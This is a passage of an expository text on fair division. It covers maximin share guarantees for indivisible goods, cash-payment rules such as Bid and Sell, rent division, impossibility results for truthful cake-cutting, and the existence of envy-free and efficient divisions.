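The limit of 2/3 comes from examples with two people who have submodular utility. Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis (2025) report in *Exact and approximate maximin share allocations in multi-graphs* that two such people can always reach it, and they report a limit of 3/4 for larger groups. Li and Sun (2026) prove the guarantees for XOS and subadditive utility in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*. Ghodsi and colleagues established the limits of 1/2 earlier.

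### Subadditive utility and the iterated logarithm

The iterated logarithm of n, written log* n, is the number of times we must take the base-2 logarithm, starting with n, to reach 1 or less. Starting with 65,536, we get 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* 65,536 = 4. Under Li and Sun's formula, each person is guaranteed 1/14 of the maximin level in groups of 3 to 16 people, and 1/30 in any larger group that could ever exist. But the fraction approaches zero as n grows without limit, so it is still unknown whether some fixed fraction works for all groups with subadditive utility.

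The iterated logarithm comes from a procedure that gives out shares in rounds. In each round, everyone without a share bids for goods from her own maximin division, and each good goes to the highest bidder. People whose winnings are worth at least half their maximin level keep them and leave. All the goods, including those already won, then become available again for the next round.

The fewer people are still waiting, the less they compete with each other. Once u is small compared with n, a round that starts with u people waiting can end with at most u · 2^(−n/(12u)) of them still waiting. The number falls faster each round, so about log* n rounds are enough. By then, one good may belong to several people, but to at most one from each round. A theorem by Feige turns these overlapping shares into a division in which each good goes to only one person, but it reduces the value guaranteed to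 each person by a factor proportional to the number of rounds.

Li and Sun also study a series of classes, introduced by Kiril Bangachev and Matthew Weinberg, that lie between subadditive and XOS utility. A utility function is q-partitioning if, whenever a bundle is split into at most q groups of goods, the groups can be given nonnegative prices that add up to the bundle's value, and no collection of groups has a total price above its own value. With q = 2, this is the same as subadditivity. If q is at least the number of goods, every good can be priced separately, and the class is XOS.

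The collector's utility for vases is 2-partitioning, because we can split the set into a pair and a single vase and price each group at 1. It isn't 3-partitioning, because if the prices of the three separate vases add up to 2, some pair must cost more than 1.

Li and Sun prove that everyone can have 1/6 of the maximin level if q is at least the number of people, and 1/4 if q is at least twice that number. So a fixed fraction is possible for some utilities that are not XOS, as long as q grows in proportion to the number of people.

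### When every good is small

As goods become smaller, the problem becomes more like dividing a cake. *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a known result for additive utility. We can give each of n people one n-th of every good, as if the goods could be cut, and then move fractions around until each good has a single owner, without anyone losing more than the value of one good. If no good is worth more than 5 percent of a person's proportional share, she therefore gets at least 95 percent of that share.

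Chekuri and colleagues prove that if utilities are submodular and every good is worth only a tiny fraction of the maximin level, everyone can get almost 1 − 1/e of that level, or about 63 percent. For goods of any size, the known guarantee is 10/27, or about 37 percent.

### Cases in which everyone can have the full maximin level

The maximin level is easier to guarantee when there are only a few more goods than people, even if utility is not additive. If n people share n + c goods and a person's maximin level is above zero, at least n − c of the shares in her best division contain a single good, and each of those goods alone gives her at least her maximin level. Feige proves that in large groups with monotone utilities, everyone can have the maximin level if the number of goods exceeds the number of people by at most about 0.93 log₂ n. With additive utility, Feige and colleagues show that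 everyone can always have it when there are five more goods than people, and that four people can also always have it with six more. Ezra and Garbuz give an example with four people and eleven goods in which they cannot all have it.

Other cases restrict the values people give to goods. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître showed that everyone can have the maximin level if all values are 0 or 1, and later work extended this to 0, 1 and 2. Bouveret and Lemaître also proved it for people who assign the same list of values to the goods in different orders. Sorting the values again gives an imaginary problem with a common order, in which everyone has the same utility function, so one maximin division satisfies them all. Picking real goods in turn then leaves nobody worse off.

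Everyone can also have the maximin level when each person gives every good one of two values, even if those values differ from person to person. *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* (2021) proves this when each person's higher value is a whole multiple of her lower one, and *Exact MMS Allocations under Personalized Bivalued Valuations* (2026) removes that condition. The 2021 paper also proves it for people who sort goods into tiers and prefer one good from a higher tier to everything in the tiers below. Both papers cover goods and chores.

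Finally, the maximin level is easier to guarantee when few people compete for each good. Christodoulou and Mastrakoulis consider goods that each interest at most two people, such as a holiday home that two of the heirs used to share. If utilities are additive, everyone can have the maximin level, however many people and goods there are. With three or more people, they prove that everyone can have 2/3 of the maximin level under XOS utilities, whereas without this restriction no fraction above 1/2 can always be guaranteed. For subadditive utilities the fraction is 1/2, and they show that no higher one is always possible.

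## Do cash payments make the maximin level attainable?

When heirs cannot divide a house, one of them can take it and pay the others. Without such payments, people with additive utility may get only a fraction of their maximin levels. With payments, they can all get the full level. Under general utility functions, however, the maximin level cannot be guaranteed to everyone even with payments.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin consider n people who share a finite set of indivisible goods. More goods never make anyone worse off. Each person also receives a payment t, which is negative if she pays, and the payments add up to zero. Her utility from a set of goods S and a payment t is u(S) + t, where u(S) is what S is worth to her in euros and the empty set is worth zero. This assumes that everyone can afford the payments and that a euro matters equally to a person whatever else she has.

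A divider can now use cash to even out the shares. Yara, who values three paintings at 5, 4 and 2, can put the first in one share and the others in a second, and move half a euro from the second share to the first. Both are then worth 5.5 to her, although her maximin level without cash was 5. In general, she picks the division whose shares are worth most to her in total and levels them:

Maxmin(u; n) = 1/n times the largest value, over all divisions, of u(S₁) + … + u(Sₙ)

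minMax(u; n) = 1/n times the smallest value, over all divisions, of u(S₁) + … + u(Sₙ)

The minmax level is also an average, because the worst payments for a chooser make all the shares equally good for her. It therefore never exceeds the maximin level, as with a divisible stock.

Payments only move utility from one person to another, so a list of promised levels is feasible exactly when their sum is no greater than the largest total value the group can get from the goods.

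### Frugal and Greedy

Suppose two people, Frugal and Greedy, share m identical goods, where m is at least 2. Frugal gets a value of 1 from any one good and nothing more from additional goods. Greedy values the complete set at 1 and anything less at 0.

Frugal's maximin level is 1, because she can put at least one good in each share. Greedy's is 1/2, because he would put all the goods in one share and have whoever takes it pay 1/2 to the other. The two levels add up to 3/2. But every division is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, since Greedy's goods are worthless to him unless he has all of them, and Frugal needs only one. Payments between them don't change this total of 1, so they can't both get their maximin levels.

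The counterexamples for additive utility without cash usually disappear when values change slightly. This one survives small changes in Frugal's and Greedy's values because the shortfall is large.

Cash payments can fail to make the maximin level attainable even when nobody is as demanding as Greedy. When Lena and Milan have submodular utility for their two bakeries and two breweries, each has a maximin level of 4, with or without cash. Any division of the companies is worth at most 7 to them in total, so with cash they can each get 3.5, but they can't both get 4.

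### Bidding for a role

An organiser who doesn't know anyone's tastes can fix a division into n shares and promise each person the average of that person's values for the shares. This promise is feasible. Rotating the shares among the people gives n possible assignments, and each person has each share once. The average total value over these assignments is therefore the sum of the promised levels, so at least one assignment has a total at least that large. The promised average is never below the minmax level, so the minmax level is feasible too. Proving this for a divisible stock and continuous utilities took much heavier mathematics.

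If the organiser puts all the goods in one share, each person is due a proportional share, u(stock)/n. The organiser can deliver this by auctioning the whole stock and having the winner pay each of the others one n-th of the winning bid. Frugal and Greedy then get 1/2 each.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin prefer rules that distinguish between these two. In their version of divide and choose for two people, both bid to be the divider. The higher bidder pays their bid to the other person and proposes two lots, each a set of goods with a payment attached. The other person then chooses a lot.

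- Frugal can secure 1 as the divider. As the chooser she can secure 1/2, since the worst offer is to take everything and pay 1/2 or take nothing and receive 1/2. If she bids x, she gets 1 − x if she wins and at least 1/2 + x if she loses. These are equal at x = 1/4, which guarantees her 3/4.
- Greedy can secure 1/2 as the divider and nothing as the chooser, because the other person may split the goods and attach no cash. Bidding x gives him 1/2 − x or at least x. He should also bid 1/4, which guarantees him 1/4.

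For two people, this guarantee is always halfway between the minmax and maximin levels. A version for n people gives everyone the minmax level plus 1/n of the difference.

The other rule, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin now call Bid and Sell, uses prices and resembles their Bid and Choose rule for divisible stocks.

1. Both people name a sum, and the lower bidder becomes the seller.
2. The seller sets a price for each good, and the prices must add up to the winning bid.
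3. The buyer buys any of the goods, or none, and the seller keeps the money and the rest.

If Frugal bids x and becomes the seller, she charges x/m for each good. She gets x if the buyer takes everything, and at least 1 if a good is left over. If she becomes the buyer, the prices add up to at most x, so some good costs at most x/m, and buying it leaves her at least 1 − x/m. Setting x equal to 1 − x/m gives a bid of m/(m + 1), which is also her guarantee.

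When Greedy is the seller, the buyer may take a single good, which spoils the set and leaves Greedy with only x/m. As the buyer, he can take every good for at most x, which leaves him at least 1 − x. These two amounts are equal at the same bid, m/(m + 1), but his guarantee is only 1/(m + 1).

| Number of goods | Frugal, divide and choose | Greedy, divide and choose | Frugal, Bid and Sell | Greedy, Bid and Sell |
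|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

Under both rules their guarantees add up to 1, so neither can get more than the guarantee if both play safe. With many goods, Bid and Sell separates them much more sharply. With three or more people, the highest bidder buys from all the others at once, paying each at that person's own prices, and then leaves. The rest repeat the procedure with the unsold goods.

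The guarantee from divide and choose depends only on a person's best and worst divisions, so it can hide large differences in preferences. Suppose two people share 20 gloves, with five gloves in each of two right-hand types and two left-hand types. The first person needs only one right glove and one left glove, of any type. The second wants all ten gloves of either of the two matching styles. Both have a minmax level of 0 and a maximin level of 1, so divide and choose guarantees each of them 1/2. Bid and Sell guarantees the first person 5/6 and the second 1/6.

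Prices also reveal more about what people want. Bogomolnaia and Moulin simulated divisions of up to seven goods between two people. When both played safe, Bid and Sell achieved on average 95 to 99 percent of the largest possible total value. Divide and choose achieved 80 to 90 percent if both had subadditive utility, but only 45 to 60 percent if one of them had superadditive utility instead.

### Is half enough for Frugal?

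In the 2022 version of their paper, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call the proportional share a "repugnant" interpretation of fairness for people like Frugal and Greedy. They imagine an impartial observer who does not know who the other person will be. Whoever it is, that person can get at least as much from the goods together with Frugal as with Greedy, and usually more. For instance, two Frugals can get 2, but two Greedys can get only 1. So they require that Frugal be promised more than her proportional share, and that Greedy be promised something, since he owns the goods as much as she does.

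No rule can guarantee someone more than their proportional share, one n-th of their value for the whole stock, without guaranteeing someone else less than theirs. Take any utility function u, and pair one person who has it with n − 1 people who value the whole stock at u(stock) and anything less at 0. The group can get no more than u(stock) in total. If each of the others is guaranteed u(stock)/n, at most u(stock)/n is left for the first person.

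The observer's argument is also weakest in the case where the guarantee matters. Frugal adds more than Greedy would when the other person can use part of the stock. But when the other person is Greedy, the total is 1 whether or not her tastes are modest, and he pays for her extra quarter. A defender can answer that a guarantee must be the same whoever the others are, so it has to reflect what she adds across all possible partners. Greedy could reply that he is not at fault for needing a complete set.

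The two requirements also rule out always choosing an envy-free division, one in which nobody prefers another person's goods and cash to her own. Only two kinds of division between Frugal and Greedy are envy-free. Either one person takes everything and pays the other 1/2, or each takes at least one good and no money changes hands. Frugal gets only 1/2 in the first case, and Greedy gets 0 in the second. Bogomolnaia and Moulin count this against envy-freeness, but someone who cares more about envy could count it against their requirements instead.

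### When one division suits everyone

Frugal wants the goods spread out, while Greedy wants them together. If the same division is best for everyone, the organiser can choose it, and the average she promises each person is their maximin level.

Cash payments make the maximin level attainable if everyone has superadditive utility. Each person's best division then puts all the goods in one share, and auctioning them as a single lot gives everyone the maximin level. For example, two people like Greedy can each get 1/2.

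With additive utility, every division has the same total value to a person, so any division gives the same maximin level, her proportional share, as with a divisible stock. The organiser can auction each good separately, with the winner paying one n-th of the winning bid to each of the others. Someone who bids her true value v for a good gains v/n after paying if she wins, and receives at least v/n if she loses. Over all the goods, she gets at least her proportional share.

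Rita, Colin and Petra each value their nine goods at 120 in total, but without cash at least one of them always ends up with goods they value at 39 or less. If the goods are auctioned separately and everyone bids honestly, each person gains a third of the highest value anyone places on each good. The nine highest values add up to 122, so everyone gets 40⅔.

Thomson describes an older rule, due to Knaster, that gives each good to whoever values it most and uses cash to give everyone her proportional share plus an equal part of the remaining value. Suppose Yara shares her paintings with Zoran, who values them at 2, 3 and 7. Giving each painting to whoever values it most yields a total value of 5 + 4 + 7 = 16. Separate auctions give each of them 8. Their proportional shares are 5.5 and 6, which leaves 4.5. Knaster's rule splits this equally, so Yara gets 7.75 and Zoran gets 8.25.

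Separate auctions work badly when utility is not additive. Frugal can secure only 1/2, by bidding 1/m on each good, and Greedy can secure nothing because he may win all the goods but one. The utility a person can secure in these auctions never exceeds her minmax level and can be lower. Suppose two people share three goods, and one of them values any one or two goods at 1 and all three at 2. Her maximin and minmax levels are both 1, but she can secure only 3/4 in separate auctions.

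### One object each

Everyone also agrees on the best division when there are as many objects as people and each person can use only one, as when housemates divide the rooms and the rent. Suppose Bea, Cyrus and Dina rent a house for 1,500 euros a month.

| | Front room | Garden room | Attic | Average value | Less a third of the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | 900 | 600 | 450 | 650 | 150 |
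| Cyrus | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 100 |
| Dina | 800 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 100 |

The last column lists what each housemate would get if all three had that housemate's preferences. The total value of the rooms to the housemates is highest if Bea takes the front room, Cyrus the garden room and Dina the attic. With rents of 700, 450 and 350, they are 200, 250 and 150 better off than with no room and no rent, and nobody would prefer another room at its rent.

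An envy-free division always meets this level. At those rents, the three rooms are worth 200, 150 and 100 to Bea, net of rent. Their average is 150 for any rents that add up to 1,500. In an envy-free division she likes her own room at least as much as the others, so she gets at least the average.

Alkan, Gale and Demange (1991), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Criteria of Justice*, proved that efficient envy-free divisions exist whenever there is enough money to distribute. The objects can be tasks, in which case the money is pay for doing them. Their result doesn't require utility to be linear in money.

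With two people, reaching the level is the same as avoiding envy, but with three or more it is a weaker condition. If the rents were 700, 600 and 200, all three housemates would still reach their levels, but Bea would prefer the attic.

Moulin (1992), in *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money*, recommends another division, which gives each person what she adds to the group's best total when she arrives, averaged over all the orders in which people could arrive. For the rooms, this comes to 750 for Bea, 700 for Cyrus and 650 for Dina, or 250, 200 and 150 after each pays a third of the rent. According to Thomson, this rule always meets the level when each person takes one desirable object, and nobody loses if another object is added.

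If there are more objects than people, a person's level is the average value of her n favourites. The level is still feasible. Giving each person 1/n of each of her n favourites uses no more than the whole of any object, since there are only n people. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, this fractional assignment is an average of assignments of whole objects, so one of those has at least as large a total value. But Thomson notes that an envy-free division may now give someone less than her level.

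Beviá's *Fair allocation in a general model with indivisible goods* (1998) shows that most results of this kind fail once a person may receive several objects. The housemates' setting therefore fits Frugal but not Greedy.

### Sharing an output

The same question arises when what is being shared depends on the people sharing it. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's model of joint production, each of n people has a number, such as her effort, and the output W depends on these numbers but not on who has which. A person whose number is x cannot be guaranteed more than the unanimity share, W(x, …, x)/n.

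They prove that this level is feasible if W is submodular, meaning that an increase in one person's number adds less to the output when the others' numbers are higher. It is then the only guarantee that nobody can improve, because every other guarantee lies below it. For two people, submodularity implies

W(x₁, x₂) + W(x₂, x₁) ≥ W(x₁, x₁) + W(x₂, x₂).

The two terms on the left are equal, so dividing by two shows that the output covers both promises. The result extends to larger groups by adding one person at a time.

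Suppose the group owns a single indivisible good, and x is what the good is worth to a person. The output is then the highest x, since the person who values the good most should have it. This function is submodular, because raising one person's value adds nothing if someone else's is already higher. Each person is promised x/n. Three heirs who value a clock at 90, 60 and 30 euros are promised 30, 20 and 10, a total of 60 euros, which the 90 euros cover.

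There is less agreement about the most a person should get. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the lowest possible limits all have the form p/n + max{0, x − p}, where p is a reference price. If the clock's market price is 60, the limits are 50, 20 and 20, which add up to exactly 90. The first heir keeps the clock and pays each of the others 20. If the clock has only sentimental value, p = 0 may be more suitable, and then nobody gets more than the clock is worth to her.

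The unanimity share is infeasible when people's contributions reinforce each other. Suppose four partners produce the product of their efforts, each between 1 and 5. The unanimity share of a partner with effort 5 is 5⁴/4 = 156.25. If three partners work at 5 and the fourth at 1, the output is only 125, less than even one of those shares. Many unimprovable guarantees are possible here. One gives a partner with effort x at least x − 0.75, which is 0.25 for effort 1 and only 4.25 for effort 5. Another guarantees 125(x − 3.75), so the three partners with effort 5 get 156.25 each and the fourth has to pay them 343.75 in total.

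## Which domains also allow truthful, envy-free or efficient division?

Rules that guarantee the same level can differ in how much people must reveal, whether anyone gains by lying, whether people envy each other and whether part of the stock is wasted. For a divisible stock, these properties depend on the preference domain almost as much as the maximin level does.

### What people must reveal

Even when preferences are not convex, an equal split of uniform commodities gives anyone with separable utility at least her minmax level, because all the shares are equally good for her. The split requires no information about preferences.

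If people have additive utility over a varied cake, an organiser has to ask questions. The last diminisher may require about 525,000 judgements from 1,024 people. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster way. Everyone marks the point that divides the cake into two parts of equal value to her, and the organiser cuts between the two middle marks. People whose marks are left of the cut share the left part, the others share the right part, and each group repeats the procedure. Everyone values her group's part at half the cake or more and shares it with half as many people, so she is still guaranteed her proportional share. With 1,024 people, each person makes ten marks, for a total of 10,240. The number of marks grows like n log n, and Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs later proved that no procedure based on such questions can do better by more than a constant factor.

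Guaranteeing an envy-free division takes far more questions. Finite envy-free procedures exist for additive utility, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin dismiss them as impractical because they need an astronomical number of cuts and questions. In the joint domain, no finite number of such questions can guarantee even the maximin level.

### Truthful rules

A rule is truthful if nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. Truthfulness requires more than a safe strategy. Under the moving knife, for example, Dev has a safe call but could gain by delaying it.

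Equal split is truthful because it ignores all reports, as *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) notes. When people divide a single commodity and each has an ideal amount, the uniform rule is also truthful. For example, if the rule caps everyone at seven hours, a colleague who wants eight gets seven. Asking for more doesn't change her share, and asking for less than seven reduces it. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that the uniform rule is the only truthful, efficient and envy-free rule in this setting.

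A cake made of uniform parcels resembles a set of commodities, except that only its owners know where the parcels begin and end. Suppose Elif and Otto both report that they value the cake uniformly, and the organiser gives Elif the left half and Otto the right. If Otto actually prefers the right half, he gains by lying, because an honest report would make the organiser split each half equally.

Truthful division is possible when each person values all the parts of the cake she likes equally and the rest at nothing. Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia found a rule for this case in which each person reports the intervals she likes. For every group of people, the organiser divides the length of cake that at least one member likes by the number of members. He starts with the group that has the lowest average and gives each member that length of cake from the parts she likes. He then repeats the procedure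 with the remaining people and cake, and throws away whatever nobody likes.

Carla likes all 12 centimetres of her cake, Dev only the 6 of chocolate and Erin only the 6 of vanilla. The lowest average is 4, for all three together, so each gets 4 centimetres they like. If Carla claimed to like only chocolate, she and Dev would have an average of 3, and she would get 3 centimetres. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) reports later findings that this rule maximises the product of people's utilities and that even a group can't gain by lying together.

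The rule relies on throwing cake away. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (2018) shows that a truthful, envy-free rule still exists for two people with such preferences when the organiser must hand out all the cake. *Chore Cutting* (2023) describes Francis's truthful, proportional and efficient rule for burdens of this kind.

### Why truthfulness fails for richer additive utilities

*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) proves that no deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional when people can value different intervals of the cake at different rates. This holds even for two people who like every part of the cake, and even if the organiser may throw some of it away.

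The proof follows one hypothetical rule through six cases. The cake has length 1 and consists of four parts, A, B, C and D, each of length 1/4. The table lists how much Elif and Otto value each unit of length in each part, where ε is a tiny number.

| Case | Elif (A, B, C, D) | Otto (A, B, C, D) | Elif must get | Otto must get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
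| 3 | ½, ½, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A, C | B, D |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A, C | B, D |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | A, B | C, D |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1 − ε, ε, 1, 1 | Nearly all of A | About half of A, among other parts |

In case 1, each must get half the cake, and we call Elif's half A and B. In case 2, Elif must still get half the length. Otto could get C and D by reporting the values from case 1, so an honest report must also give him C and D.

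In case 3, Elif can't get more than half the length, because otherwise she would report her case 3 values in case 2, where she cares only about length. Otto needs about half of C and D to reach his proportional share. Together with Elif's proportional share, these conditions force an equal split of each half. We call the parts she gets A and C.

In case 4, Elif again can't get more than half the length. She could get A and C by reporting her values from case 3, and these are now her two favourite parts, so the rule must give her both. Case 5 works like case 2, because Otto can't get more than half the length and can get C and D by reporting his earlier values.

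In case 6, Elif could get A and B by claiming that the cake is uniform, so the rule must give her nearly all of A. Otto can't get noticeably more than half of C and D, or he would report these values in case 4. That half is worth 1/4 to him and his proportional share is about 3/8, so he also needs about half of A, which the rule can't give him if Elif gets nearly all of it.

Bu and colleagues extend the impossibility proof to rules that guarantee only 97.5 percent of the proportional share, and leave smaller fractions open. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) still lists the impossibility as the current state of knowledge in September 2026. The impossibility also holds on every domain that contains these utilities, including the monotone and general ones. With additive utility the minmax level equals the proportional share, so on those domains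 no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee even the minmax level.

### Ways around the impossibility

Bu and colleagues give a truthful and envy-free rule for a narrower domain, in which everyone's values change in steps and rise in the same direction. Advertisers, for example, may all prefer slots nearer the top of a page, though some care more about it than others. People take turns, and each divides what is left into intervals that she values uniformly. When k people remain, including her, she receives the least valuable end of each interval, one k-th of its length. If she is honest, she gets exactly one k-th of the remaining value. She can't gain by lying, because a false report changes only where the intervals begin and end, and the lower end of any interval is worth at most one k-th of it. Bu and colleagues also prove that even in this domain, no truthful and efficient rule guarantees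 everyone any fixed positive fraction of her proportional share, so their rule can't be efficient as well.

Lotteries also allow truthful division for all additive utilities that are nowhere negative and have no indivisible lumps of value, as *Truthful Fair Division* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2010) shows. The organiser divides the cake into n shares so that, according to the reports, each person values all the shares equally, and then assigns the shares at random. On average a person receives one n-th of her true value for the cake whatever she reports, and if she is honest she receives it with certainty.

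The argument also works for some non-additive utilities. Suppose a person's utility is a concave function of several measures, so that she never prefers a gamble to its average. If she lies, she receives one of n shares at random, and on average they contain one n-th of each measure. If she is honest, she receives exactly one n-th of each measure for certain, so lying cannot make her better off.

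Mossel and Tamuz have a second rule for people whose utilities are not all the same. The organiser draws a division at random and uses it if everyone reports getting more than one n-th. Otherwise he uses the first rule. A lie can only make him reject a division that gives the liar more than one n-th, or accept one that doesn't. Under this rule, everyone's expected value is above one n-th.

No deterministic rule can be truthful, give everyone exactly one n-th when all reports agree, and give everyone more when they differ. Suppose all reports agree and the first person gets a share S. If she actually values every part of S and nothing else, she can get everything she values by reporting what the others report. A truthful rule must therefore also give her all of S when she reports honestly. That leaves the other n − 1 people at most (n − 1)/n of the cake by their shared measure, so they can't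 all get more than one n-th.

Bu and colleagues object that people differ in their attitudes to risk, and that a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find. They propose the weaker condition that any lie that might help a person must also put her proportional share at risk. Divide and choose meets this condition, because a divider who cuts unequally may be left with less than half. The moving knife does not meet it. After Dev has taken 2 centimetres, Carla values the remaining 10 at 10, and calling honestly would give her 5. She can safely wait until the slice is worth 6, because even if Erin calls first, at least 4 will be left, which is Carla's proportional share. Erin would call only at 7 centimetres, so Carla gets 6. Bu and colleagues construct an envy-free rule that meets the condition. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) gives a proportional rule under which a lie can cost a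 person her proportional share even if she knows the reports of everyone but one other participant.

### Envy-free division

In an envy-free division, each person likes her own share at least as much as anyone else's, so it is worth at least her minmax level. With additive utility, the minmax level equals her proportional share. With convex preferences, an envy-free division may give people less utility than an equal split. For example, if two people mix equal amounts of white and blue paint, as Hana does, and one gets all the white and the other all the blue, neither envies the other but both have utility 0.

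In the joint domain, an envy-free division always exists, because everyone is indifferent between the shares of a division that splits all the measures equally. Outside this domain, most results concern a segment that n people divide into n adjacent pieces. In 1980 Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall independently proved that an envy-free division exists if nobody ever prefers an empty piece and preferences are continuous. Continuity means that if a piece is a favourite in divisions arbitrarily close to a given division, it is also a favourite in the given division. The theorem does not require utility functions, and a person's favourite piece may depend on how the whole segment is cut.

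David Gale's version of the proof resembles the coloured-triangle argument. For each way of cutting the segment, every person distributes a total weight of 1 over her favourite pieces, giving none to empty pieces, and the weights change continuously as the cuts move. The average weights for the n pieces add up to 1, so we can treat them as the lengths of another set of pieces. This gives a continuous map from cuttings to cuttings that keeps every empty piece empty. Any such map sends some cutting to the division into equal lengths, and in that cutting every piece has the same total weight. By Birkhoff's theorem, we can then assign the pieces so that everyone gets one to which she has given some weight. To keep the weights continuous, people must also give a little weight to near-favourites, but this error vanishes in the limit. Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2025), in *Lower bounds on the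 number of envy-free divisions*, prove that there are always at least two envy-free divisions, and that for some preferences there are only two.

People may dislike parts of the stock and still never prefer an empty piece. This is true of the landowners with several development plans whom Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni study. Under any one plan, the n parcels are worth 1 in total, so at least one is worth 1/n or more, which is better than nothing. Dall'Aglio and Maccheroni prove that such people can always divide a segment, a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent without envy into parcels with straight edges.

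### When people may prefer nothing

Partners who divide assets and debts may prefer an empty share. In *Envy-free division using mapping degree*, Avvakumov and Karasev (2019) show that when n such partners must divide a whole segment, an envy-free division always exists if n is a power of a prime, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. For every other n, they construct preferences for which none exists.

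The proof uses a signed count of solutions, which starts at 1. As preferences change, the count can change by the number of ways to choose k of the n pieces, for k between 1 and n − 1. For four people these numbers are 4 and 6, so the count stays odd and can't reach zero. For six people they are 6, 15 and 20, so the count can reach zero, since 1 + 20 − 15 − 6 = 0.

The counterexamples require unusual preferences, in which a person's choice depends on the other pieces as well as her own. Everyone in them has the same preferences, so if these came from a continuous utility function of a person's own piece, the segment could be divided into equally good pieces and nobody would envy anyone. Avvakumov and Karasev wrote in 2020 that if each person has her own utility function and cares only about her own piece, the existence of an envy-free division is an open question whenever n is not a prime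 power.

When shares can be arbitrary instead of intervals, the positive result on envy-free division still holds if the number of people is a prime power, since the growing ball used for equipartitions turns any stock into a segment. The counterexamples for intervals do not carry over, because many more divisions are possible. Bogomolnaia and Moulin list as an open problem whether an envy-free division exists for other group sizes, beginning with six people.

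Several variations show how much depends on the exact question.

- If the organiser may drop unwanted pieces and give some people nothing, Avvakumov and Karasev show that an envy-free outcome exists for every n.
- If a person's choice may also depend on which pieces her neighbours at a round table receive, Jojić, Panina and Živaljević (2023), in *Cooperative envy-free division*, still prove existence for prime powers.
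- If people divide land into convex plots of equal area, Avvakumov and Kudrya (2019), in *Vanishing of all equivariant obstructions and the mapping degree*, prove existence for prime powers. They find counterexamples when n is neither a prime power nor twice one, which happens first at 12. For six and ten people the answer is unknown.
- If only two groups share the stock, a division without envy between them exists for any continuous utilities and any number of people. *Cutting a Cake Fairly for Groups Revisited* (2023) obtains it from a theorem by Forest Simmons and Francis Su, which cuts a segment at most n times so that all n people find the two parts equally good.

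### Efficient division

An equal split of commodities is envy-free but often inefficient, and a market can remove the inefficiency. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, everyone receives the same budget of play money and buys the bundle she likes best, at prices that make total demand match the stock. Such prices exist if preferences are convex and having more of every commodity is strictly better.

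The result is envy-free because each person could have bought anyone else's bundle. Everyone finds it at least as good as an equal split, because everyone can afford one. It is also efficient. If another division were better for someone and worse for nobody, her new bundle would cost more than her budget and everyone else's would cost at least their budgets, so the bundles together would cost more than the whole stock. Farid and Greta's trade, which leaves him with 8 kilos of flour and 4 litres of milk, leads to such an equilibrium, with a kilo of flour and a litre of milk at the same price.

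This rule is not truthful. At those prices Farid spends two thirds of his budget on flour. If he pretends that he always spends 60 percent on it, flour becomes cheaper, and he ends up with about 7.7 kilos and 4.5 litres, which he values at about 268 instead of 256. Truthfulness and efficiency conflict more sharply for cakes. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013) derives from an earlier theorem that, when people may value intervals at different rates, the only truthful and efficient rules let one person dictate the division. For uniform goods and additive utility, Bu and colleagues cite a truthful compromise by Richard Cole and co-authors that gives everyone at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of her utility in the division with the largest product of utilities.

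When extra amounts can be useless, convex preferences do not guarantee that a division can be both efficient and envy-free. Suppose two people share 1,000 square metres of land, and each values only the area she has beyond the 600 she needs for a house. Their preferences are convex. If one of them has more than 600, the other envies her. If neither does, both have utility 0, and the division is inefficient because giving all the land to one person would help her without hurting the other.

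In 1974 the economist Hal Varian showed that efficient envy-free divisions may also fail to exist when preferences are not convex. For example, suppose two people like Ivo, who values a share at the larger of its two amounts of paint, divide two litres of white and one of blue. Because their tastes are identical, an envy-free division must give them the same utility. That utility can't exceed 1, since they can't both have more than a litre of white, and there is only one litre of blue. But if one person takes all the white and the other all the blue, their utilities are 2 and 1, so the first is better off than in any envy-free division and the second is at least as well off. A market fails here too, because both would buy only the cheaper colour if the prices differed, and at equal prices each would want a litre and a half of a single colour.

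Dietrich Weller proved in 1985 that a varied cake always has an efficient envy-free division if utilities are additive and no part of the cake is a burden.

### The domains compared

The second column of the table concerns the maximin level in the additive, convex and joint domains and the minmax level in the others.

| Domain | What a rule must ask to secure the level | Truthful rule for that level, without lotteries | Envy-free division | Efficient and envy-free division |
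|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | About n log n questions | None | Always exists | Always exists if no part is bad |
| Separable and convex | Nothing | Equal split | Equal split | Exists if more of everything is strictly better |
| Separable, not necessarily convex | Nothing | Equal split | Equal split | May not exist |
| Joint domain | No finite number of cut and value questions is enough | None | Always exists | May not exist |
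| Monotone | At most n − 1 rounds of cutting | None | Always exists | May not exist |
| General | At most n − 1 rounds of cutting | None | Exists if n is a prime power, otherwise open | May not exist |
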